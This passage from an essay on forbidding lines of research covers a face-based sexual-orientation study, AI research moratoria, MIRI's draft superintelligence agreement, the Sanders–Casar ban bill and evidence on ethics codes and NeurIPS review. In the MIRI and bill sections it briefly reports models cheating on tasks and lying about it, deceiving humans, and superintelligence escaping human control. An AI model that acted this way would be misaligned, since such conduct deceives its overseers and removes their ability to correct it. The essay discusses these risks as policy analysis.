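Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that the model might have learned how people present themselves in photographs. They surveyed 8,000 Americans online and found differences between gay and straight respondents in make-up, glasses and facial hair. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, they could pick out the lesbian 63 percent of the time by asking only whether each wore eyeshadow. Six more yes-or-no questions raised this to 70 percent, about as good as the model's result from one photograph. In 2019 John Leuner repeated the experiment on new photographs and confirmed that a computer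 could beat chance, even when he heavily blurred the faces. These results don't undermine the finding that a model can predict sexual orientation from photographs, but they make the hormonal explanation look much weaker.

Kitcher's argument fits the study imperfectly. Gay people are a disadvantaged group, and the law punishes them in dozens of countries, but Wang and Kosinski never claimed that they were unsuited to anything. The claim about hormones comes closest to what Kitcher had in mind. The evidence for it was inconclusive, and readers could easily take a high score as proof of the theory. As Silk notes of research on sex differences in mathematics, the public often misses the limits of a correlation. Someone who accepts Kitcher's premises would have good reason to omit the hormone claim, or at least to demand much better evidence first. Those premises still need support here, because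 nobody has shown that most readers overrated the theory or that gay people suffered as a result.

Premise 3, that the evidence will be inconclusive, fails for the prediction itself, because the evidence that a computer can beat chance on dating photographs is fairly good. But a police force might use such a program, and could do terrible harm whether the program was right or wrong about a particular man. This danger is closer to Sinsheimer's worry that institutions will misuse discoveries. The warning might also have helped gay people by prompting websites to protect their photographs, which would count against premise 2. To judge whether the study was justified, one would need to know whether a less detailed warning would have worked as well.

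A ban on such studies could easily backfire in the way Kitcher describes. People might conclude that the technology must work very well if governments are afraid to let anyone test it. A ban would also have stopped the critics from collecting the evidence that weakened the original explanation.

### Who would decide?

These arguments do not settle who has the right to apply them. Barrett Emerick (2021), in *The Limits of the Rights to Free Thought and Expression*, denies that academics have a moral right to pursue any scholarly question they like, even if they do so politely. But if a scientist has no right to do some research, it does not follow that a government should have the power to stop her, because governments leave many wrongs unpunished when enforcement would be worse.

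Sinsheimer thought it might be wisest to admit that people should not trust themselves to direct inquiry at all. He mentioned the Inquisition and Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist whose political backing helped him suppress genetics. Those examples are a good reason to keep politicians from judging which theories are true, but a weaker reason to keep them out of decisions about danger. A legislature can restrict work on a deadly virus without judging any biological theory.

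Leaving the decision to scientists is also a problem, because they gain from the research while other people bear much of the risk. In March 1977 Daniel Callahan, director of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, argued that the public must have a central role in making policy and that scientists should be open about what they did not know. Sætra and Fosch-Villaronga defend open science, but they would still leave the final decision to politics, including on how and when scientific developments can be pursued.

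Kitcher's ideal, set out later in his book, is a group of citizens with different outlooks who learn from experts what research could achieve, come to understand one another's needs, and then decide together what science should aim for. He offers this as a standard for judging real institutions and does not propose an actual assembly. Neither an uninformed vote nor a committee of only scientists would meet the standard.

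Who should decide whether to leave a question unpursued probably depends on the kind of harm. When the harm comes from prejudice, as in Kitcher's cases, the individual researcher should decide, because official action tends to strengthen the prejudice. When one laboratory could endanger millions of strangers, they have a much stronger claim to a say, and only governments can give them one. A legislature could set a narrow rule in public, specialists could apply it to particular work, and a separate body could hear appeals. The rule would also have to meet Cohen's demand for a general principle.

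Mistakes in even a well-designed prohibition are hard to correct, because the prohibition may stop the research that would show it to be unnecessary. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by giving the prohibition an end date and requiring its supporters to argue for renewing it, using whatever evidence scientists can gather by permitted means.

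## Proposals to forbid lines of AI research

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed that expert boards review AI research proposals, as similar boards do for medical research. The boards would decide whether each proposal was ordinary work on one kind of task, such as a better spelling checker, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. Ordinary work could go ahead. Work that might lead to AGI could lose its funding or be partly or completely banned, though Yampolskiy would exempt research on keeping such systems safe.

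A board could have applied this test fairly easily in 2013, when most AI programs did one job. Now a single language model can check spelling, write software and summarise a medical file, and engineers use much the same methods to build a small model for one company as a large one for the public. A board that applied the test strictly would have to restrict much of the field. This would probably include the work of the researcher with the cheaper training method, since her discovery would make general models easier to build.

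### Research that might create conscious machines

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. By consciousness he means having experiences, such as pain. His argument is roughly this:

1. A conscious machine might be able to suffer.
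2. Nobody understands consciousness or suffering well enough to tell whether a particular machine does.
3. Software is easy to copy, so one mistake could create suffering on an enormous scale.
4. So researchers should not take the risk until they understand it much better.

Suppose a company runs ten million copies of a program, and experts think there is a 1 percent chance that programs of that design suffer. The expected number of copies that suffer is 100,000. But because the copies share a design, either none of them suffers or all ten million do.

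Metzinger's proposed moratorium has an end date, and he wants researchers to use the time before then to work out which features of a system would make suffering possible. Governments could then lift the ban early, extend it, or replace it with narrower rules. Theoretical work on consciousness could continue during the ban, which partly answers the worry that a ban stops the research that would show it to be unnecessary.

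The word "knowingly" causes more trouble. Some theories tie consciousness to how information moves through a system, which a computer could imitate. Others tie it to living bodies, or to physical structures that ordinary computers lack. A researcher who believes a theory of the second kind could say in good faith that her work risks nothing, and a company that has never considered the question doesn't knowingly risk anything either.

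Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas are more permissive in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025). They want organisations to prioritise research on understanding and assessing AI consciousness, so that nobody mistreats a conscious system. Under their principles, organisations may try to build such a system only if doing so would contribute significantly to that goal and they have effective ways to minimise suffering. They should proceed in stages, consult outside experts, and avoid overconfident claims about their systems. They should share their findings but withhold details that would help irresponsible people build conscious machines.

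The disagreement is partly about whether companies might create a conscious system by accident while trying to build a better assistant. If they might, somebody has to learn how to recognise one, and experiments may help. If conscious machines are likely to appear only when someone sets out to make them, a moratorium would prevent most of the danger with little downside. Like the professional codes, Butlin and Lappas's principles are voluntary, so the least careful organisations can ignore them.

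### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, has produced a far more detailed plan for restricting research. In November 2025, four members of its technical governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a draft that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. Their case for it has five steps:

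1. Artificial superintelligence might escape human control and cause human extinction. Many experts put the chance that future AI will do this at around 10 percent.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably share human aims, and developers are not on track to find out in time.
3. Societies do not accept risks of this size elsewhere. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.
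4. If only cautious developers stop, others will carry on.
5. So all countries should halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades.

Scher and colleagues support premise 1 with a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. The survey is good evidence that many specialists are worried, but weaker evidence about the risk itself, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. They support premise 2 by pointing out that developers still cannot stop users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers, or stop models from cheating on tasks and lying about it. These faults may be fixable, but it is hard to argue that developers have already fixed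 them.

Someone who agrees that the risk is 10 percent could still prefer another remedy, such as licensing developers. Scher and colleagues reply that a licensing authority would not know how to make superintelligence safe either. They concede that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies", which puts their proposal within the exception Marchant and Pope allowed for the most severe and unavoidable risks. They also admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money, end the American lead in the technology, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse.

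The agreement would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published later that year, took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

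Governments would check compliance mainly by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, specialised, and made by only a few suppliers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

### Why a cap on computation would need a research ban

A model's ability depends on how much computation its developers use and how good their methods are, but a cap limits only the computation. If methods improve threefold each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a model as good as one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the original methods. That is slightly more than the usual estimate of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

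The comparison is only about computation. Methods have improved a great deal since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, so a model trained under the cap after three more years of progress would be much better than GPT-4.

Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The 95 percent confidence interval was about 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

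| Assumed rate of improvement | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth after three years | Time until it was worth 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed halves every 14 months (1.8-fold a year) | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | About 5 years |
| Threefold a year | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | About 2.8 years |
| Fourfold a year | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | About 2.2 years |
| Computation needed halves every 5 months (5.3-fold a year) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | About 1.8 years |

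Even the slowest rate would erode the cap within a decade. But all these calculations assume that a better method helps small and large models equally, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) casts doubt on that. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations in small models and found that most saved much less computation than earlier estimates implied. Most of the gains they could explain came from replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, and they concluded that methods for small models had improved far more slowly than people had assumed.

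If that pattern continues under a cap, progress would be slower than the table suggests. The pattern might not continue, however, because thousands of engineers who now look for ways to train huge models well would have a strong reason to look for ways to train small ones.

Governments could instead leave research unrestricted and lower the cap on training computation every year. If training efficiency tripled annually, they would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, and to 10²² a little over a year later. But small training runs are much harder to detect. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed could do about 2.5 × 10²³ in a year without anyone monitoring them. After three years of such efficiency gains, a year-long run on the same cluster could match what nearly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have achieved at the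 start, which is more than the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1.

The best argument for including research in the agreement is that monitoring chips can work only while dangerous models need thousands of them, and research on better methods could remove that need. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous, or thinks it will always need huge numbers of chips, has much less reason to accept the research ban.

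### What Article VIII would forbid

Article VIII of the agreement contains the research ban. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, a version of the text on the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, restricted research has five categories:

- better methods for creating the most advanced models, if they would make the models more capable or make it more efficient to develop, deploy or use AI;
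- ways to spread training across scattered computers, or to train models on ordinary consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in making AI chips or their components;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The researcher's method falls into the first category because it would make developing advanced models ten times as efficient. It wouldn't matter that she had no harmful purpose, or that her own experiments were small.

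The other categories mostly protect the monitoring system. If someone learned to train a powerful model on a million home computers, inspecting data centres would achieve much less. Better chips would let a small, unmonitored cluster do more. A new approach to AI might need so little computation that a cap would not affect it.

That last category is the broadest. Computer scientists worked on AI long before machine learning dominated the field, and many still write programs that reason with explicit logical rules, including some that check mathematical proofs or draw up timetables. Read literally, Article VIII would restrict research on these programs, although few people think a better timetabling program brings superintelligence closer.

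An international agency would have a division called Research Controls to deal with such cases. It would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the division examine it. Governments could not do Banned research and would have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. The division could tell researchers who asked where the boundaries lay, and could change the boundaries and categories as conditions changed.

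This flexibility addresses one of Marchant and Pope's objections, because an agency can correct a bad definition faster than a legislature. But it also means researchers couldn't tell from the text alone whether they could continue. Article VIII does not classify the cheaper training method as Controlled or Banned, so the researcher would have to ask the division. She might well drop the project rather than wait for an answer that could change a year later.

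The text's rules on Banned research cover much more than experiments. They forbid governments to assist, encourage or share such work, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A public university could not offer a course on how to do the work, and a government agency could not give it a grant. This provision applies to governments, so each country would still need its own laws to stop a private lecturer or publisher. In the United States, such laws would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraints on speech.

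The list mostly excludes ordinary applications of AI. Scher and colleagues want people to keep access to current, safe applications, and a hospital could still write software that used an existing model to sort patients' letters. But the list does cover some useful work. If an engineer found a way to train advanced models so that they needed half as many chips to run, her work would be restricted because it made AI more efficient to use, although it could save the hospital money.

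Safety research could also be hard to separate. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable, since a model that misunderstands its instructions is not much use. The division could classify such work as Controlled, and would often need to, because the halt is meant to give people time to make AI safe.

### How Article IX would enforce the ban

Article IX concentrates on people because research can be done with a notebook, which makes it harder to track than chips, which are large, expensive and countable. The international agency could interview researchers who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on closely related ones. It could also monitor where they work and place auditors inside organisations whose work was hard to tell apart from restricted research. Each country would have to punish violations severely enough to deter them.

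Article IX also covers accidental discoveries. Countries would set up secure channels for reporting them, so a programmer who discovered the tenfold saving while fixing a fault could report it safely. But she would still know how the method worked, and she would probably attract the agency's attention if she changed jobs.

These measures would be a considerable burden on people who had done nothing wrong. An engineer who once improved training methods at a large company could face interviews and employment checks years after moving to another field. Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent. Whether a similar system could detect forbidden AI research is a separate, difficult question.

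Supporters can reply that most researchers would stop if the law required it, and that large projects need colleagues, money and chips, any of which could expose them. The agreement could slow progress a great deal even if some violations went undetected. But if superintelligence needed only one clever idea, a single undetected project could defeat the agreement.

No government has adopted the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and described a version that countries could adopt in stages. American policy has since moved further away. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

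### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

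The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. A system that only equalled a good accountant, lawyer and programmer might have met the early definition but not the later one. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

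The bill would probably have more effect through its list of warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, says the text lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

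All these prohibitions apply to systems, which makes the bill quite different from Article VIII. A mathematician who proved a theorem about self-improving AI, or a professor who taught it, would not have developed, possessed, funded or deployed a system. The researcher could apparently work out and publish her cheaper training method, as long as her small test models had none of the six characteristics. The pause might stop a company from using the method for a large training run.

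The bill would still restrict much research in practice, because AI researchers learn mainly by building things. A scientist who trained a small model to see whether it could design better models would have developed a forbidden system if the experiment succeeded. Someone who created a deceptive model to test ways of detecting deception could have the same problem, and so could an outside tester who kept a copy of a dangerous model. The ban on funding could also apply to a foundation that paid for the work. To protect safety research, the law would need a clear exception for such experiments.

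The researcher might also break the law through her choice of tools. If she asked an AI system to find the saving and it succeeded, that would be evidence that the system could greatly accelerate AI research. Her company could then be in trouble for possessing the system, even though the discovery itself was legal.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw leading companies' current models, citing the sponsors' own statement that today's models can "automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research and development. This could plausibly count as "greatly" accelerating research, though the point is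 debatable.

Supporters of the bill may not see this as a defect, since they want to stop the most advanced work now. Casar said the bill would immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* notes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Even so, developers would need to know which of their systems were legal, and a word like "greatly" is too vague to settle that. The uncertainty matters because people could go to prison for up to 20 years for some reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

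ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar responded to this kind of concern by saying the bill would not pause all AI and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Developers could keep improving a narrow program that reads X-rays, but they would have more trouble with a general model that proposed new drugs, because the same knowledge of chemistry might help someone design a poison.

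Another objection is that a ban in one country would only let foreign developers catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would provide about six months before the nearest Chinese company reached the same level, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would provide perhaps a couple of years. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry opposed a mandatory pause without an international deal. His bill would instruct the government to seek such agreements, but the American restrictions would apply whether or not other countries signed them.

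Some people who build AI support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. The newspaper also says the bill is unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill was still in committee in autumn 2026 and will lapse if it does not pass before that Congress ends in January 2027.

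In November 2026, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it. A ban could allow a person to find a better training method herself but forbid a company to let AI systems do the same work unsupervised. Because engineers already use AI to write much of their code, the drafters would have to decide how much human involvement was enough.

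### Slowing development and making research visible

Some public appeals about superintelligence do not ask for a research ban. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. This is stronger than a request to slow down, because it sets no date on which development could resume. But it covers only building superintelligence, so a signatory could consistently support research on training methods. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put the prohibition into practice, but their research ban goes beyond what people signed.

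Calls to slow development, such as the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", are weaker proposals. They concern how fast companies build more powerful systems and do not identify any subject that scientists should avoid.

Capping the computing power used to train models would give the world more time to prepare, but could lead to a bigger jump in ability later. If companies wait a year before their next large training run and methods improve threefold in the meantime, the delayed run will be three times as effective. A ban on research without such a cap would still let companies build more powerful models by buying more chips, although this is the most expensive route.

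Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, has suggested making all AI research visible instead of forbidding some of it. Researchers could then continue, but other scientists, governments and the public could see their work. A company could not secretly use a new method to gain a large lead, and outside experts could warn of a danger before anyone trained a large model. Countries that could see one another's research would also have less reason to race out of fear that a rival was secretly ahead.

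Visibility would restrict freedom less than Article VIII would, and nobody would have to distinguish Controlled from Banned research. It would also let safety researchers study the most advanced methods, which companies now often keep secret.

However, it would spread those methods to everybody, including people the cap was meant to stop. If the researcher published her tenfold saving, every government and company with chips could use it at once, and a fixed cap would weaken faster than if she had kept quiet. Visible research therefore works best if the main danger comes from secrecy and racing between large developers, and works badly if the main danger is that many small groups will soon be able to build a dangerous model.

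## Whether codes change what researchers do

There is little evidence on whether professional codes lead researchers to avoid dangerous work. Most of it concerns everyday decisions about software or how researchers describe their results, and hardly any concerns decisions to drop a research question. If codes already led researchers to avoid dangerous work, there would be little need for bans or review committees.

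### An experiment with the ACM code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code's effect most directly. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 situations. They based seven of these on questions programmers had posted in an online forum and took four from an earlier study of company codes.

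Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half of them, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. In each situation, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's diesel cars kept within pollution limits only when their software detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write software to evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in this or any other situation, among either students or professionals. Emerson Murphy-Hill told his university's news service (NC State, 2018)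 that the ACM's effort to maintain a robust code was admirable, but that the profession now had to ask what else would promote ethical behaviour.

A study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, so this result does not prove that the code is useless. The professionals' answers about the test-evading software are compatible with the code having made them about 13 percentage points less willing to write it, or about 24 points more willing. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics.

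The experiment also measured only what people said they would do. Developers answering a questionnaire face no pressure from a manager to deliver software and no risk to their income, so real behaviour is probably worse than their answers suggest. A code might still help more at work than on a questionnaire, for example if colleagues discuss it or an employer enforces it, but neither happened in the experiment. Participants also made decisions about matters such as user data and honesty to customers, not about what to study.

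Knowing about a scandal seemed to matter more than reading the code. None of the 19 students who later mentioned the Volkswagen case had been willing to write the test-evading software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. This is only a hint, because knowledge of the case wasn't randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. But it suggests that teaching people about real failures may work better than giving them a list of principles.

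Earlier research on codes in other fields has produced mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present and two that found no significant effect. The literature is hard to summarise. For example, they count a 1996 study of college honour codes and company codes as favourable, whereas Mittelstadt lists it among those that found little effect. He gives more weight to a later analysis that pooled many studies. It found that merely having a code made no detectable difference to unethical behaviour, but that codes did have an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* similarly concludes that guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions.

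Professional societies rarely enforce the computing codes against anyone's choice of work, and many developers do not know the codes exist. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the experiment said they were familiar with the ACM and knew it had a code.

### What authors wrote when NeurIPS asked about harm

NeurIPS ran a larger, less controlled test in 2020, three years before it adopted its code. It required every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact on society, good and bad. Like the codes, this requirement obliged researchers to think about harm, but the resulting statements are public.

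For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. In about 10 percent of papers, the researchers in effect declined to provide a statement, which the rules allowed for very theoretical or general work. The shortest statements read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

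Authors also used more positive words than negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit without using one of these words.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Bias or fairness came up in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent, the environment in 10 percent and effects on jobs in 6 percent. Some authors mentioned no harms, and some said outright that there were none. Others described benefits at length and then added a sentence saying that somebody might misuse the work. A common defence was that a paper only improved on existing methods and so made no new kind of misuse possible.

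Efficiency was the most common theme on their list, appearing in 30 percent of statements, and authors often treated it as good in itself. Several wrote that cheaper computation would save energy or let more people use a technology. A few saw drawbacks, and one team warned that its techniques could make surveillance devices more affordable. The researcher with the cheaper training method could have written a typical statement by mentioning lower electricity bills and wider access, then adding a line about misuse.

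Part of the trouble was that NeurIPS gave authors little guidance and little reason to take the task seriously. It said on one page of its rules that a paper could not be rejected solely because of its impact statement, and on another that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds. In a survey of 50 researchers, most spent less than two hours on the statement. Authors also wrote it at the end of the project, when they had usually done the experiments and had a strong reason to want the paper accepted.

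The statements still had some value. Three-quarters of the papers classed as theory included at least some discussion, although NeurIPS had made it optional for very theoretical work. In the same survey, 16 percent said they had sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement said that thinking about the consequences was the most valuable part. These findings are evidence of reflection, but neither analysis measured whether anyone later chose a different project.

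In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist whose questions include whether authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. The organisers said authors wanted both more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how to discuss it. Ashurst and colleagues point out that the 2020 statement did not count towards the page limit, but a discussion of harm now does, so it competes for space with the technical results.

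### How often ethics review stops a paper

In 2020 NeurIPS also began asking ethics reviewers, who are volunteers from several disciplines, to advise on papers that the ordinary reviewers had flagged. The organisers have published figures for several years.

| Year | Papers flagged or reviewed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 reviewed | 4 rejected, 7 accepted on conditions |
| 2021 | 265 flagged, of 9,122 in the main programme | 1 rejected; 8 accepted on conditions, and all 8 finally accepted |
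| 2022 | About 500 flagged (474 by a later count), of 10,858 | At least 4 serious enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditions |
| 2023 | 502 flagged, of 13,321 | No figures given |

The 2020 figures come from Computational Complexity (2021), a computer science blog that reproduced the organisers' account. VentureBeat (2020) also reported the four rejections. That year's rejection rate looks high because only papers that might otherwise be accepted went to ethics reviewers. In 2021 the organisers sent ethics reviewers every flagged paper, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). The organisers wanted the review to teach authors and "not to police submissions".

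Most problems that reviewers found concerned methods or disclosure. Authors had used photographs without consent, relied on datasets that their creators had withdrawn, or failed to discuss how someone might misuse a face generator. Reviewers usually asked for a fuller discussion in the paper, and sometimes for new experiments or a different dataset. The one main-programme paper rejected in 2021 needed changes too large for the authors to finish in time.

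NAACL, a conference for research on language, had a similar record in 2021. It sent 143 of its 1,797 main submissions to an ethics committee. Across the conference, seven papers received a conditional acceptance, and six of them were eventually accepted (NAACL, 2021).

A low rejection rate could mean that few papers are unethical, that authors fix the problems, or that reviewers miss them. Bengio and colleagues give reason to worry that reviewers miss them. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, about half of such experiments would have produced a single match, so the reviewers' choices were not purely random. But whether a paper got an ethics review depended heavily on who read it.

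The ethics reviewers disagreed with one another too. Most of the flagged papers had two ethics reviewers. In about a quarter of these cases one saw an ethical problem and the other did not, and in about a third neither saw one. The organisers also searched for terms associated with face recognition, surveillance and withdrawn datasets, and found papers that nobody had flagged. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar search the following year and reports that 103 of the 419 flagged papers in the main programme had no apparent ethical issue.

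NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of submissions flagged fell from 4.37 percent in 2022 to 3.77 percent in 2023, and from about 25 percent to 11 percent in the datasets programme. The organisers took this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be true, but the form had also changed, and main-programme reviewers now had to name a specific concern, so the drop could instead reflect reviewers flagging papers more carefully.

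The process in 2026 is still mainly advisory. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires the checklist but not a broader impacts section. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the ordinary programme committee decides which papers to accept and that ethics review is not a disciplinary process. The committee may reject a paper for a gross violation of the code, but this is rare, and in past cases it has invited authors to revise and resubmit. The handbook allows heavier penalties, including withdrawing a paper's published status. If the researcher submitted her training method, an ethics reviewer might ask for a paragraph on misuse but would be very unlikely to keep the paper out.

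### Why medicine is different

Mittelstadt argues that this weakness has causes beyond how one conference works. Writers on AI ethics often borrow their principles from medicine, where ethics does seem to guide practice. He thinks the principles work there because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

- **A common aim and a duty to someone.** Doctors are supposed to promote the patient's health, and law and professional rules require them to put the patient first. An AI developer in a company has no patient, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders.
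- **A long professional history.** Doctors have argued over their obligations for centuries and revised them after scandals. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and the current version gives detailed guidance on particular practices. AI developers come from many fields and share no such tradition.
- **Tested ways of turning principles into practice.** Hospitals have ethics committees, written policies and a stock of earlier cases. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.
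- **Legal and professional accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a lawsuit or lose her licence. Outside areas such as data protection, AI developers face little that is comparable.

One objection is that doctors also work under commercial pressure and drug companies also answer to shareholders. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation keeps these pressures from overriding patients' interests. This is a good reply, but it means that the law, rather than the profession's ethics, deserves much of the credit for protecting patients. Medicine's history is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the Tuskegee study went on for forty years even though American doctors had a code throughout.

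The comparison also fits developers better than researchers. A company that sells a program for sorting job applications could owe a duty to identifiable people, the applicants. A scientist who studies training methods has no comparable group, but neither does a biochemist who studies an enzyme, and she doesn't need a medical licence. Medicine's system mostly leaves basic research in biology alone, so even a complete copy of it might leave basic research in AI alone.

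Mittelstadt adds that harm from AI is often remote, and cites evidence that professionals behave worse when they are far from their potential victims. The researcher with the cheaper method is very far from hers, because other people would have to train a model with her method and misuse it before anyone got hurt, and she might never hear of it.

### Licensing as a remedy

Mittelstadt proposes, among other measures, licensing the developers of high-risk AI, starting with systems such as face recognition for the police. He finds it odd that states license doctors and other professionals but not the people who build systems to replace their judgment. Developers could also be penalised by losing their licence, whereas computing codes lack such a penalty.

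Americans have already argued over a similar idea, the licensing of software engineers. In 1998 the Texas engineering board became the first in the country to recognise software engineering as a field it could license. The ACM and the IEEE's Computer Society were working through a joint committee at the time to define what software engineers should know. The ACM's council came out against licensing in 1999, and in 2000 the ACM withdrew because the committee had become too closely identified with licensing.

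The ACM objected mainly that nobody yet knew enough about building reliable software to certify that a person could do it, so a licence would give the public false assurance. The ACM also thought that a system designed for civil engineers suited programmers badly, because candidates for an engineering licence had to pass a general exam that included subjects such as chemistry and thermodynamics, which many excellent programmers had never studied.

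Supporters of licensing thought the public needed a way to tell who was competent, especially when software controlled aircraft or medical equipment. They thought even an imperfect exam might keep out the worst candidates. The IEEE's Computer Society continued to support the idea and helped establish the national exam that ended in 2019 after few people took it.

The United States never really tried a compulsory licence for software, so the exam's failure doesn't show that one would fail. Even in Texas, the law largely exempted engineers who worked on their own employer's products, as most programmers do.

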